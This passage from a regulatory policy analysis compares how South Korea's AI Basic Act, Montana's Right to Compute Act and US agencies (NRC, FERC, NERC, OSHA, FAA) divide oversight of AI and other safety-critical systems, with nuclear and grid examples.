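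Under the equivalence clause in Article 34(3) of the Act, an AI business that has taken comparable measures under another law counts as having met the Act's safety duties if the case is listed in an annex to the decree. The clause does not remove the duty to tell users about the AI.

The annex should prevent most duplication for the laws it lists. A company can look up whether its sector law counts, whereas EU manufacturers are still waiting for the European Commission to decide which requirements it will limit. But the reliability of each entry depends on how well the sector law was compared with the AI law. The Ministry of Science and ICT consulted sector authorities on the decree, including the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which regulates South Korea's reactors. These authorities know their own laws best, but they also have an interest in getting them accepted.

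The ministry's example of an equivalent law was the Digital Medical Products Act, a recent statute for medical software. Nuclear safety law is a less obvious match because, although it requires far stricter proof of safety than the AI Basic Act, it was not written with machine-learning models in mind.

The science ministry knows that a strict law can miss problems particular to AI. In its guideline, it compares the Act's risk management duty with four other laws, on digital services, software, networks and personal data. It finds that the software law covers technical defects and security weaknesses, but not algorithms that change as they learn or whose results vary unpredictably. None of the four is a sector safety law. Comparing the duty with nuclear law in the same way would show whether a reactor licence covers the AI duties.

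The US nuclear regulator's review of its own guidance shows that such a check is feasible. *International Regulatory Frameworks for AI in Nuclear Power Plants* (Han, Jeon and Kim, 2026) reports that the review covered 517 regulatory guides and found possible gaps in fewer than 100. South Korea's science ministry could use a Korean review of similar scope to decide which AI duties to leave in force. A blanket entry in the annex could instead remove the duty to explain the training data because the nuclear regulator had examined physical equipment such as pumps.

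### One reactor-control system under two laws

The cooling model from the nuclear example, which handles a drifting sensor badly, would face different AI duties in the EU and South Korea.

| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that cools the reactor | Outside the high-risk infrastructure category, under the Commission's draft guidelines | High-impact if it could significantly affect life or safety |
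| Copy that cools the transformer | Probably high-risk if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity | High-impact on the same condition as the reactor copy |
| Training data | The vendor must use representative data for the transformer copy only | The vendor must explain the data in outline for both copies |
| Examination before use | The nuclear regulator examines the reactor copy | The nuclear regulator examines the reactor copy |

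South Korea's Act covers both the nuclear and the electrical parts of a plant, so nobody has to decide which part the turbine hall belongs to, as the EU's awkward boundary requires. It also avoids the EU's odd result, in which the less dangerous copy of an AI system is subject to more AI duties than the more dangerous one.

It may still do little about the sensor, because the vendor could write an honest outline of its training data and a reasonable risk plan without noticing that drifting sensors are missing from both. The EU's requirement for representative data addresses the problem more directly, but not for the reactor copy. In both places, an engineer at the nuclear regulator who asks about drifting sensors has the best chance of finding the fault before the system starts.

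If the Korean decree treats nuclear licensing as equivalent, the Korean and EU systems would be even more alike. The nuclear regulator would be in charge of the copy used in the reactor, and the AI authority would have little role. South Korea would still have one advantage, because its government would have had to decide that nuclear law gives comparable protection and could reverse that decision by amending the decree. The EU exclusion rests on a borrowed definition, so nobody had to make that comparison.

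### How Korea's nuclear and transport authorities have responded

The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission commented on the decree and also partly funded research on the overlap by Han and colleagues. They warn that plant operators could face "redundant and overlapping regulations" under AI law and nuclear law. They object that the Act classifies AI mainly by where a company uses it, so even a simple monitoring aid in a nuclear plant might be high-impact. They would prefer a scheme graded by autonomy and the consequences of failure, like the 2024 scheme from British, Canadian and US regulators.

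Their proposal is sound, but they overstate the problem. A system must also be capable of a significant effect, and the decree's criteria include severity, so a simple monitoring aid could fall outside the category. So far the category has covered too little. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government did not think any service in the country yet qualified as high-impact. It said Level 4 self-driving vehicles, which under set conditions need no driver ready to take over, could qualify later. This suggests officials already give some weight to autonomy.

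The transport ministry is trying to get more of these vehicles onto the road. On the day the Act took effect, it published a plan for a self-driving test city, *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026). The ministry notes that South Korea was the first country to set safety standards for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a driver on standby, but admits that the country was slow to adopt AI-based driving and now lags behind its competitors. To catch up, it plans to offer companies regulation-free trials across a whole city, with large-scale collection of training data.

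The trials would be "free of regulation" but still overseen, because the plan includes measures for managing safety. The plan is in tension with the AI Basic Act, however. If a Level 4 car is high-impact, its maker needs a risk plan and human supervision even in a city meant to have few rules, unless the decree treats the trial's safety conditions as equivalent. The two ministries will have to settle this before companies can know which rules apply.

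### Montana's infrastructure clause

Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act mainly limits regulation. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any state or local restriction on the lawful use of computers that infringes people's rights to property or free expression must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. One section deals with infrastructure that AI controls.

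The section applies when a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. Legislators took the list of facilities from a 2021 trespassing law, which appears in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025). The list includes power plants, substations, electrical control centres, transmission lines, railway tracks, switching yards and dams, but not airports or aircraft. It is easy to apply because facilities such as substations are easy to identify. But because the law was written to keep intruders out, the list is a poor guide to what AI could damage. For example, it probably would not cover an aggregator of home batteries.

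An AI system is critical under the Act if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the Act does not define that term. Other state laws, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024, used it for decisions about people's jobs, loans and housing. Opening a circuit breaker is not that kind of decision, but a court would probably read the term broadly enough to cover it, because otherwise the infrastructure section would have almost no effect. The Act excludes AI for narrow procedural tasks and cybersecurity.

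A deployer covered by the section must write a reasonable risk management policy. In doing so, it must consider the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an international standard that the Act calls "ISO/IEC 4200" (presumably ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation), or another recognised framework. These frameworks help a company organise its work on risk, but they do not specify how many sensor failures a boiler controller must survive in testing.

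The deployer writes the policy "after deploying the system", and the Act sets no deadline. AI could therefore be operating fuel valves before anyone has written down what might go wrong. The Act also designates no authority to read the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one.

The original, tougher bill would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators replaced this requirement with the risk policy. The quoted wording left room for a safe handover, which matters because a shutdown rule can be dangerous if it ignores the state of the equipment. The requirement was also the only part of the section that would have changed how the machinery worked.

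The Act could even weaken sector regulators, because its limits on government apply to the rules and permits of every state and local agency. A dam's owner can start using a learned model to control the dam without justifying it to anyone. If a state regulator banned this, the owner could argue in court that the ban was broader than necessary. The regulator would then have to justify the ban, though public safety would be a strong defence.

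#### A federal plan is enough

Montana's equivalence clause, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), reads in full: "A plan prepared under federal requirements constitutes compliance with this section." The clause does not require the plan to mention AI. Read literally, it would let a grid company rely on a cyberattack response plan prepared under federal requirements, even if the company's new AI dispatcher had never been tested under realistic conditions.

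A court might reasonably read "plan" to mean one that manages the risks of the AI system. The clause would then rarely apply, since US nuclear and grid regulators do not generally require a separate plan for AI risk. On a broader reading, the clause is very generous. In both cases the deployer never has to write the same plan twice, but no official checks the federal plan against the risks of the AI. South Korea's clause at least requires the government to name the laws it accepts.

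#### Imitators and alternatives

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, adopted a model Right to Compute Act in 2025. Ohio legislators introduced a version the same year that also called for a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. By contrast, a 2025 California bill, SB 833, proposed requiring state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the AI and approve its actions before it takes them. That would give more protection than a written policy alone, but it would be impractical for a system that has to act within seconds.

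### Why a state may not be able to regulate a reactor

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Where Congress has reserved a whole subject for the federal government, a state law on that subject is invalid even if it agrees with every federal rule. Montana accepts federal plans, which helps to avoid conflict but cannot give the state power over a reserved subject.

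Nuclear safety is one such subject. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility challenged the ban, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because California had argued that unsolved waste problems could make nuclear power unexpectedly expensive. States could still decide whether they needed a plant and what electricity should cost. But the Court held that the federal government "has occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers that Congress had given to the states.

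Montana could not avoid this by describing its AI clause as an economic measure, because the Court added that a state could not regulate how a nuclear plant is built or operated, even for reasons other than safety. A rule about AI that controls reactor cooling regulates how a plant is operated. The question is theoretical in Montana, which has no nuclear power plant, but if a state with reactors copied the clause, the question would arise immediately.

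State laws with only a remote effect on nuclear safety can still apply. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court let a nuclear worker who had reported safety problems sue an employer under state law. By that reasoning, a state could probably apply a general AI law to a plant's hiring software. The Commission's draft similarly distinguishes a plant's hiring software from its reactor controls.

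States have more freedom to regulate electricity. Federal law gives the federal energy regulator authority over wholesale sales and transmission between states, so a state could not control how an AI system sets prices in a wholesale market. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland scheme that guaranteed a power plant a different price from the one set in the federally supervised market. But states keep most authority over power plants and local distribution. They may also act to keep their electricity service safe and reliable, as long as they do not contradict federal reliability standards. Montana could therefore probably require a real safety test for AI at a gas plant, but it has chosen not to.

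Aviation is closer to nuclear power. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a city's night-time ban on jet take-offs, and several federal appeals courts have treated aviation safety as a largely federal subject. A state that told airlines how to supervise AI in the cockpit would probably lose in court. The rule for railways is more flexible. A state may regulate a safety issue until federal regulators cover it, which is a good way to prevent gaps because the state can act on AI that controls trains while the federal regulator is still deciding.

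### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could also override state AI laws in areas where states now have power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every such federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

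The most developed proposal in Congress is a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

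As of early December 2026, the US has no general federal AI law that overrides state laws. Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

The June draft would probably leave Montana's clause in place, because it would freeze state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), whereas Montana's clause applies to companies that use AI in their facilities. The distinction between development and use is less clear for a utility that trains its own model, or for a state rule that a plant may use only models tested in a certain way. Such a rule formally binds the plant, but it also determines how the developer has to test the model.

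If Congress overrode laws on the use of AI as well, sector regulators would be almost the only public bodies examining AI in power plants and on railways. This would change little in Montana, because nobody enforces the state's clause. The audits in the June draft would not replace the lost oversight. An auditor might examine how a large AI company manages its most capable models, but would be unlikely to test how one of them behaves when it controls a boiler with a faulty sensor.

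A broad override could also weaken sector regulation, because states do much of it. State commissions regulate local electricity networks, many states inspect boilers, and California issues permits for driverless vehicles. If Congress did not exempt this work, a law meant to end duplication between AI rules could stop a state boiler inspector from asking how software controls a boiler's valves.

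## Cybersecurity at US nuclear plants: drawing a line between two regulators

Having two federal regulators can also leave some equipment covered by neither. In January 2008 FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved eight mandatory cybersecurity standards for the power grid, each of which exempted facilities regulated by the NRC, the nuclear regulator. The NRC was preparing its own cybersecurity rules, but they would not cover all the equipment in a nuclear plant. FERC, the NRC and NERC, which writes and enforces the grid standards, took until November 2010 to settle who was responsible for the rest.

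### Equipment between the reactor and the grid

Engineers call this other equipment the balance of plant. It includes the turbine, the generator and the main transformer. If it fails, customers may lose power, but the reactor can normally shut down safely.

The turbine control system shows why the boundary is hard to draw. It opens and closes the valves that let steam into the turbine, and so determines how much electricity the plant produces. An attacker who closed those valves could take 1,000 megawatts off the grid within seconds. The reactor would usually have to shut down too, so the attack would disrupt the grid and activate the reactor's safety systems.

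The gap came from the word "facilities". FERC saw a nuclear plant as a group of facilities, only some of which the NRC regulated. FERC (2009) later acknowledged that in nuclear law a facility is the whole plant, including the cooling towers and the switchyard. On that reading, the exemption removed the turbine controls from the grid standards even though the NRC did not plan to cover them.

In April 2008, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) at a joint meeting that the NRC's cybersecurity rules "go up to a certain point, and end". No company had complained about this gap. The two commissions had begun meeting after the 2003 blackout, which shut down nine US nuclear plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NRC Sign Memorandum of Agreement on Grid Reliability* (2009). In September 2008, FERC proposed applying the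 grid standards to whatever the NRC did not regulate, in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008).

### Why the nuclear industry objected

FERC received 23 sets of comments, 17 of them from companies that owned or ran nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, argued that there was no gap because every plant had adopted its cybersecurity programme by May 2008, and the programme covered the turbine and generator. FERC praised the programme but refused to rely on it, because Congress had called for mandatory standards and a promise to a trade body could not replace a rule with penalties.

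The institute also pointed to the NRC's maintenance rule, which covers equipment whose failure could cause a reactor shutdown, and to the NRC's coming cybersecurity rule, which would cover systems that support safety. FERC replied that both rules covered only part of the balance of plant. The NRC's staff agreed with FERC, and so read their own agency's rules more narrowly than the companies did.

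Their engineering argument was better. The institute maintained that few systems, if any, served only to keep electricity flowing. FirstEnergy, a plant owner, warned that splitting the equipment between two cybersecurity schemes could be unsafe. Ontario's grid operator doubted that anyone could clearly divide such an interconnected plant. Canada had avoided the problem by putting the whole plant under its nuclear regulator.

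Companies also feared duplicate inspections, records and training. American Electric Power predicted higher costs without a matching gain in protection, but FERC's order gives no figure for those costs. FERC called the burden speculative. It noted that no company had identified a grid standard that conflicted with the NRC's rules, and suggested that a plant could combine both sets of requirements in one operating manual.

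### Order 706-B and its timetable

On 19 March 2009, FERC issued Order 706-B, which placed all balance-of-plant equipment under the grid standards. An owner could ask NERC for an exception for any item that the NRC's cybersecurity rules covered, and FERC expected NERC to consult the NRC before deciding.

This was a sensible default. Under the 2008 exemption, equipment that both agencies overlooked had no mandatory protection. Now such equipment had a regulator, and an owner who wanted to be exempt from one set of rules had to show that the other applied.

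The NRC issued its own rule the same month. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, required plants to submit a cybersecurity plan by 23 November 2009, and all 65 sites did so. Each plan became a condition of the plant's licence once the NRC approved it.

Complying with the grid standards would take longer. NERC proposed that plants meet most requirements by the latest of three dates:

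- 18 months after FERC approved the timetable;
- 10 months after the regulators had settled which systems belonged to whom;
- for work that required a shutdown, six months after the first refuelling outage that fell at least 18 months after approval.

For a reactor that refuels every two years, the last of these could mean waiting up to four years. FERC was more worried about the date that depended on sorting the systems, because NERC had not explained how the exception process would work or when it would end. FERC's *Order Addressing Compliance Filing and Requiring Further Compliance Filing* (2009), issued that December, gave NERC 30 days to supply the details so that the commission could judge whether the process allowed "open-ended delays". FERC accepted the plan in March 2010, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts NERC's Implementation Plan Regarding CIP Standards* (2010).

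### What the memorandum settled

The NRC and NERC signed an agreement that took effect on 30 December 2009. Under NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the NRC would inspect digital systems that could affect safety, security or emergency preparedness, and NERC would inspect those that maintained the supply of electricity. Each would enforce its own rules and share any inspection finding relevant to the other. NERC also agreed to consult the NRC before penalising a nuclear plant or ordering it to fix a problem, in case the action made the reactor less safe.

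These arrangements were useful, especially the last one, since an order to disconnect a vulnerable controller could itself disturb a running reactor. But the memorandum did not assign the turbine controls to either regulator. The NRC would inspect them if an attack on them could harm safety. Otherwise NERC would, because they kept the power flowing. The industry and the NRC's staff disagreed about whether such an attack could harm safety.

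### Every plant gives the same answer

NERC surveyed every owner to find out where the line fell at each plant. FERC wanted the answer by October 2010, and Balch & Bingham's *NERC Seeks to Shorten Time for Comment on Survey* (2010) reports that NERC asked to cut the survey's comment period to 14 days to save time. NRC staff joined NERC at four regional workshops to explain the task, and owners had until 24 June to reply.

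According to the NRC staff's *Talking Points*, every owner placed its whole balance of plant under the NRC. The owners reasoned that this equipment was important to safety because an attack on it could affect reactivity, a measure of how far the reactor's chain reaction is from holding steady.

The answer was convenient because it gave the companies the single regulator they had asked for in 2008. It was also technically defensible, because conditions in the reactor change when the turbine valves close suddenly. The equipment had changed little since the NRC's staff described the gap, so the outcome depended on how directly a system had to affect the reactor before the NRC's rule covered it.

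On 9 August NERC accepted the result on condition that each owner tell the NRC in writing which balance-of-plant systems it considered important to safety, and add them to its cybersecurity plan. This stopped an owner from calling its turbine controls a nuclear safety matter to escape the grid standards and then leaving them out of its nuclear plan. If the NRC decided that a system was outside its authority, the grid standards would apply, according to Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010).

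The NRC's commissioners accepted responsibility on 21 October 2010, when they decided to read the cybersecurity rule as covering balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety" (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2010). They expected this to improve safety and efficiency. On 26 November the NRC wrote to NERC that no balance-of-plant systems would fall under the grid standards, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards and Nuclear Balance* (2010).

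The table follows the turbine controls through the dispute.

| Date | Cybersecurity rules for the turbine controls |
|---|---|
| January 2008 | The grid standards exempt them if "facility" means the whole plant. The industry's voluntary programme covers them. |
| March 2009 | Order 706-B puts them under the grid standards unless NERC grants an exception. |
| December 2009 | The memorandum gives them to NERC, unless an attack on them could harm safety. |
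| June to August 2010 | The owner declares them important to safety, and NERC accepts this on conditions. |
| October to November 2010 | The NRC takes responsibility for them. |
| Afterwards | The owner must protect them under a plan that the NRC has approved. |

The grid standards formally covered the turbine controls for about 20 months, but owners never had to meet most of the requirements. FERC accepted the timetable in March 2010, so the earliest general deadline would have fallen around September 2011, after the NRC had taken over. The NRC's rule gave plants until the end of 2012 to block the most likely routes of attack and protect their most important components, and NEI reports that they did so. Full programmes took several more years. Order 706-B closed the gap in authority long before owners had to show an inspector that the turbine controls were secure.

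### Whether one regulator was enough

The 2010 decision put the equipment under a regulator that could examine each plant closely. The 2007 Aurora test had shown that attackers could wreck a generator by opening and closing its breakers at the wrong moments. At a meeting in March 2010, an NRC official described visiting two nuclear plants to check their defences against such an attack (transcript in NRC, *Joint Meeting of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, 2010). NERC's chief executive, Gerry Cauley, admitted that NERC had struggled even to get the classified details to the right people. NERC dealt with about 3,100 companies, whereas the NRC oversaw just over 100 reactors.

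Cauley also thought the NRC had the better kind of rule, because NERC's standards listed protections and were "frozen in time" while threats changed. The NRC required plants to withstand a defined type of attack and let them propose how to do it. Cauley was not sure NERC could do the same, because it oversaw too many companies to review a separate plan for each.

The NRC's later record is reasonably good. Its Inspector General concluded in 2019 that the agency's cybersecurity inspections generally gave reasonable assurance that plants were protecting their digital systems. The Inspector General also warned of a future shortage of qualified inspectors and found that the NRC lacked measures of how well the protections performed. Utility Dive reports that the NRC has since revised its guidance, partly to address issues that arose during inspections.

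The industry's main complaint was that the rule covered too much. *Endorsement of NEI White Paper* (Gross, 2020), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, explained that owners had interpreted "affecting reactivity" differently. Some counted only equipment that could change the reactor's power by more than 20%, while others counted anything that could cause an uncontrolled change. Two plants could therefore treat the same minor pump controller differently, even though the regulators had supposedly drawn a clear line ten years earlier.

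Under the single-regulator arrangement, some grid expertise also seems to have been lost. In 2012 NERC began to grade its protections by how much an attack could harm the grid, but the nuclear guidance did not make the same change. In 2020 the institute asked the NRC to adopt a similar scale. Balance-of-plant equipment would count as critical if an attack could cut the plant's output to zero within 15 minutes. Its level of protection would then depend mainly on whether the grid could lose more than 1,500 or 3,000 megawatts. The turbine controls of a single 1,000-megawatt reactor would still count as critical, but would usually need only the lowest level of protection.

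If the institute was right, the delay led to wasted effort rather than weak security. But the institute represents the companies that would save money, and its scale is weak because it is applied to one plant at a time. An attacker might find the same flaw in turbine controls at ten plants and take 10,000 megawatts off the grid at once. Spotting that danger takes knowledge of the whole grid, which NERC has and nuclear inspectors usually lack.

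The NRC and NERC renewed their memorandum in 2015, so they still had a way to share such knowledge. NERC also kept some direct oversight of nuclear plants. Its standards committee unanimously rejected a request to exempt them from reporting physical events to NERC, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Rejects Nuclear Reporting Carve-out*.

### AI that links a reactor to grid demand

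Suppose a utility uses an AI agent to match a reactor's output to demand. The agent reads data from the grid, predicts demand, and sends new targets to the turbine controls. It lowers output at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and raises it in the evening. The reactor's power has to change with the amount of steam the turbine takes.

The default in Order 706-B would work well here. Regulators could make one body responsible for the whole agent until another accepted a specific part of it in writing. NERC's conditions would also help, because a utility moving the agent from one regulator to another would have to show that the new regulator's safety plan covered it.

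Sorting systems plant by plant would work less well for the AI agent than for turbine controls. Turbine controls stay in one building and do one job, so an owner can list them once and update the list when the equipment changes. The agent might run in a distant control centre and direct several gas plants as well as the reactor. Retraining could also change how strongly it affects the reactor without any change to the plant's equipment. The boundary between nuclear and electrical parts in the EU's draft guidelines has the same weakness.

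The cybersecurity rules also deal with attacks, but the agent could cause trouble without being attacked. If it mistook a holiday for a normal working day, it might order a large, unneeded increase in output. As with the AI dispatcher, the command would come from an authorised system, so neither the NRC's cybersecurity rule nor NERC's would necessarily require anyone to test for the mistake.

Another grid standard, approved in FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standard for Nuclear Plant Interface Coordination* (2008), is a better starting point. It requires nuclear plants and grid companies to coordinate their operating limits. FERC (2018) describes the standard's purpose as making the limits used to run the grid consistent with the requirements of nuclear licences. A plant and a grid company could use this process to agree how far and how fast the agent may change the reactor's output. They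 would still need to test the agent, the turbine controls and the reactor together, because a forecasting error could make the reactor change power repeatedly for no reason even if every command stayed within the agreed limits.

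## Workplace safety and clean air law: how older general statutes met sector regulators

In the turbine dispute, the agencies found a gap and then had to negotiate a boundary. Congress has sometimes put a rule for dividing authority into the general law itself. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 does not apply to working conditions over which another federal agency "exercises" authority. A 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drop its limits on radioactive emissions if it finds that the nuclear regulator already protects the public well enough. Both rules have been in use for decades, with quite different results.

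### When another agency "exercises" authority

The 1970 Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces safety standards for most private workplaces. The Act also gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Some industries, including railways and aviation, already had federal safety regulators. Under section 4(b)(1), the Act therefore does not apply to "working conditions" over which other federal agencies "exercise statutory authority to prescribe or enforce standards or regulations" on occupational safety or health.

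Congress did not explain how much authority OSHA loses when another agency regulates a hazard. If a railway regulator has rules about train brakes, OSHA might lose authority over the whole railway industry, or only over the hazards of faulty brakes.

Railway companies argued that their whole industry was exempt from OSHA's standards. After an inspector visited Southern Railway's repair shop in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in October 1973, OSHA cited the company for ten minor violations. Southern admitted the violations and conceded that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had not regulated employee safety in repair shops, but it argued that the FRA's other safety rules exempted every railway worker.

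The Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Southern Ry. Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Com'n* (1976). It pointed out that Congress had turned down earlier versions of the bill that would have displaced OSHA whenever another agency had authority, even if it had not used it. The court took "working conditions" to mean the area where an employee normally works, so rules about trains did not stop OSHA from regulating the repair shop.

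Three other railways lost later that year in the Fifth Circuit's *Southern Pacific Transportation Company, Petitioner, v. W. J. Usery, Jr* (1976). When OSHA cited the railways, the FRA had regulated only certain operating equipment and accident reporting. The judges did not believe that Congress wanted accident-reporting rules to displace standards that prevent accidents.

But the Fifth Circuit also refused to keep every OSHA standard in force until the FRA had written its own version. The result depended on how the FRA described what it was regulating. Comprehensive FRA rules on fire protection would displace all of OSHA's fire standards, even on details the FRA had left out. An FRA rule on portable extinguishers, however, would leave OSHA's standards on fire alarms in force. The FRA could also displace OSHA by formally deciding that nobody should regulate a particular condition.

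A regulator can have good reasons for such a decision. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Termination* (1978) records that the agency had decided against requiring walkways on railway bridges because of their cost and the other safety problems they would create. Still, this version of the rule lets a sector regulator remove a protection without proving that workers are safe. The Fifth Circuit itself called the arrangement anomalous because displacement depended on "unilateral action by the FRA" rather than a neutral agency's decision.

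Plans for future rules did not count as an exercise of authority. In March 1975 the FRA had announced that it was considering its own workplace standards, and the railways argued that this announcement counted. The Fifth Circuit thought it would be "ludicrous" for a proposed ventilation rule to stop OSHA from enforcing an identical rule already in effect. The FRA dropped the proposed standards in 1978, so if the railways had won, workers in repair shops would have lost OSHA's protection without getting FRA standards to replace it.

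The Federal Railroad Administration explained that it had too few inspectors to enforce detailed workplace standards, and that covering shops and offices would mean building a capability OSHA already had. It kept responsibility for the movement of trains and equipment over the rails, so it protected track workers from approaching trains but left most hazards of their welding equipment to OSHA. It also kept some matters where an ordinary workplace standard could cause harm, since protective equipment that makes sense in a factory, for example, might muffle the sound of a train.

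A narrow reading still lets sector rules displace OSHA where they deal with the same danger. In *Columbia Gas of Pennsylvania Inc v. Marshall*, an appeals court found that a federal pipeline rule covered "the exact conditions" gas workers faced when connecting to a live main, and held that OSHA had no authority over the matter.

### A drilling barge that the Coast Guard had never inspected

The Supreme Court took up the question after an accident on a barge called Rig 52. In June 1997 the barge was in Louisiana's inland waters, drilling a gas well more than two miles deep. Gas leaked from the well, spread through the barge and exploded, killing four of the crew and injuring two others.

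The Coast Guard investigated only what it called "purely vessel issues". It said it did not regulate drilling in state waters and lacked the expertise to analyse the failure of a well. Rig 52 was also an "uninspected vessel", a category with far fewer Coast Guard rules than the 14 types of ship the agency inspects. OSHA, relying largely on the Coast Guard's findings, cited the owner, Mallard Bay Drilling, for failing to evacuate the crew promptly, having no emergency response plan and not training the crew for emergencies. The penalties totalled $13,230.

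Mallard Bay did not deny the charges but argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate safety on the barge. The Fifth Circuit agreed, despite its 1976 decision against the railways. In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc.* (2002), all eight participating Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that an agency's "mere possession" of authority it has not used cannot displace OSHA, and neither can its rules on other subjects. The Coast Guard had rules on life preservers and fire extinguishers for uninspected vessels, but none on the dangers of drilling from a barge in inland waters. The company's lawyer had conceded that, under the company's reading of the law, a Coast Guard rule solely about marine toilets would have ended OSHA's authority over the barge.

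The Supreme Court left open whether "working conditions" means a particular hazard or the area where someone works, because OSHA won under either reading. It also said an agency can exercise authority by issuing specific rules or by asserting comprehensive authority over a whole category, as the Coast Guard had done for inspected vessels. OSHA had agreed in 1983 that it could not protect seamen on those ships even from hazards that no Coast Guard rule addressed. Such a broad claim of authority may be reasonable when the regulator inspects the ships and has many rules for them, but another agency might make the same claim with few rules or inspections.

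The decision preserved OSHA's authority over barges like Rig 52 but could not require inspections, and OSHA acted in this case only after four people had died.

### Cabin crew and a claim without rules

In July 1975 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, claimed sole authority over the health and safety of crew on aircraft in operation. It declared that its programme "fully occupies and exhausts the field", according to *Applicability of Certain OSHA Standards to Cabin Crew Members on Aircraft* (Galassi, 2014), a memorandum to the regional offices of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA accepted the claim and did not regulate in this area.

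The FAA's reason was that crew safety could not be separated from the design and operation of the aircraft. This was partly true. Stricter limits on cabin noise, for instance, might require thicker panels, which would change the aircraft's design. But the claim covered every workplace hazard, including many unrelated to how an aircraft flies.

*Further Delays in Implementing Occupational Safety and Health Standards for Flight Attendants* (Stefani, 2001), a report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the FAA had issued no standards for cabin crew's workplace hazards in the 26 years since it claimed this authority. Its rules on evacuation, firefighting equipment and crew seats did protect crew in an accident, but it had published only non-binding advice on everyday hazards such as contact with blood. A flight attendants' union asked for standards in 1990, and the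 FAA refused seven years later, saying it had to use its rulemaking resources for more pressing safety problems. That was a sensible priority for an aviation regulator, but OSHA could not set the standards instead while the FAA's 1975 claim stood.

The FAA began preparing rules in May 2000 but stopped in August, when it agreed to work with OSHA. That December a joint team reported that four of the seven sets of OSHA requirements it had studied could apply in aircraft without affecting aviation safety, and that the other three needed more analysis. OSHA then helped prolong the gap that the FAA's claim had created. It withdrew its staff while a new presidential administration settled its priorities, and in April 2002 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2002) told a member of Congress that OSHA had still not set a date for the team to meet. Stefani pointed out that the FAA could have written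 a rule on reporting injuries by itself, but the FAA declined to do so unless the joint team recommended it.

Congress intervened in 2012, and the FAA changed its policy in August 2013. The notice in the Federal Register (2013) lets OSHA apply three standards to cabin crew, covering noise, information about hazardous chemicals, and bloodborne diseases. Airline associations had objected that no urgent safety problem justified the change, and some preferred voluntary programmes. The FAA replied that the standards would not compromise aviation safety and that all airlines should follow the same ones. OSHA began enforcing them in March 2014, nearly 39 years after the FAA's original claim.

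Much of that claim still stands. OSHA still cannot apply its other safety standards or the general duty clause in the cabin, and the change does not cover pilots. The FAA also declined to consider cosmic radiation, cabin air quality or the design of food carts.

Nobody knows how many people the gap hurt. Stefani found that airlines kept injury records in different forms and that neither the FAA nor OSHA collected them. But a machinists' union told the FAA that some airlines had forbidden flight attendants to wear protective gloves, which would be hard to defend under OSHA's bloodborne pathogens standard. The case is good evidence that a regulator can hold authority for decades without using it.

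### Splitting hazards at nuclear plants

The NRC and OSHA avoided a similar dispute by dividing responsibility for nuclear plants by type of hazard. Under their current agreement, the NRC covers radiation, the chemical dangers of radioactive materials, and plant conditions, such as a fire risk, that could make those materials unsafe. OSHA covers industrial hazards, such as falls and electric shocks, that do not involve radioactive materials. The agencies first agreed on this division in 1988, and the NRC still instructs its regional offices on how to apply it (NRC, 2022).

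One piece of equipment can therefore have two regulators. If an AI system controlled a crane in a reactor building, OSHA would normally regulate the risk of dropping a load on a worker, and the NRC would regulate the risk of dropping one on used fuel. The agencies in the cybersecurity dispute instead tried to assign each piece of equipment to one regulator, and struggled with turbine controls that affected both the grid and the reactor.

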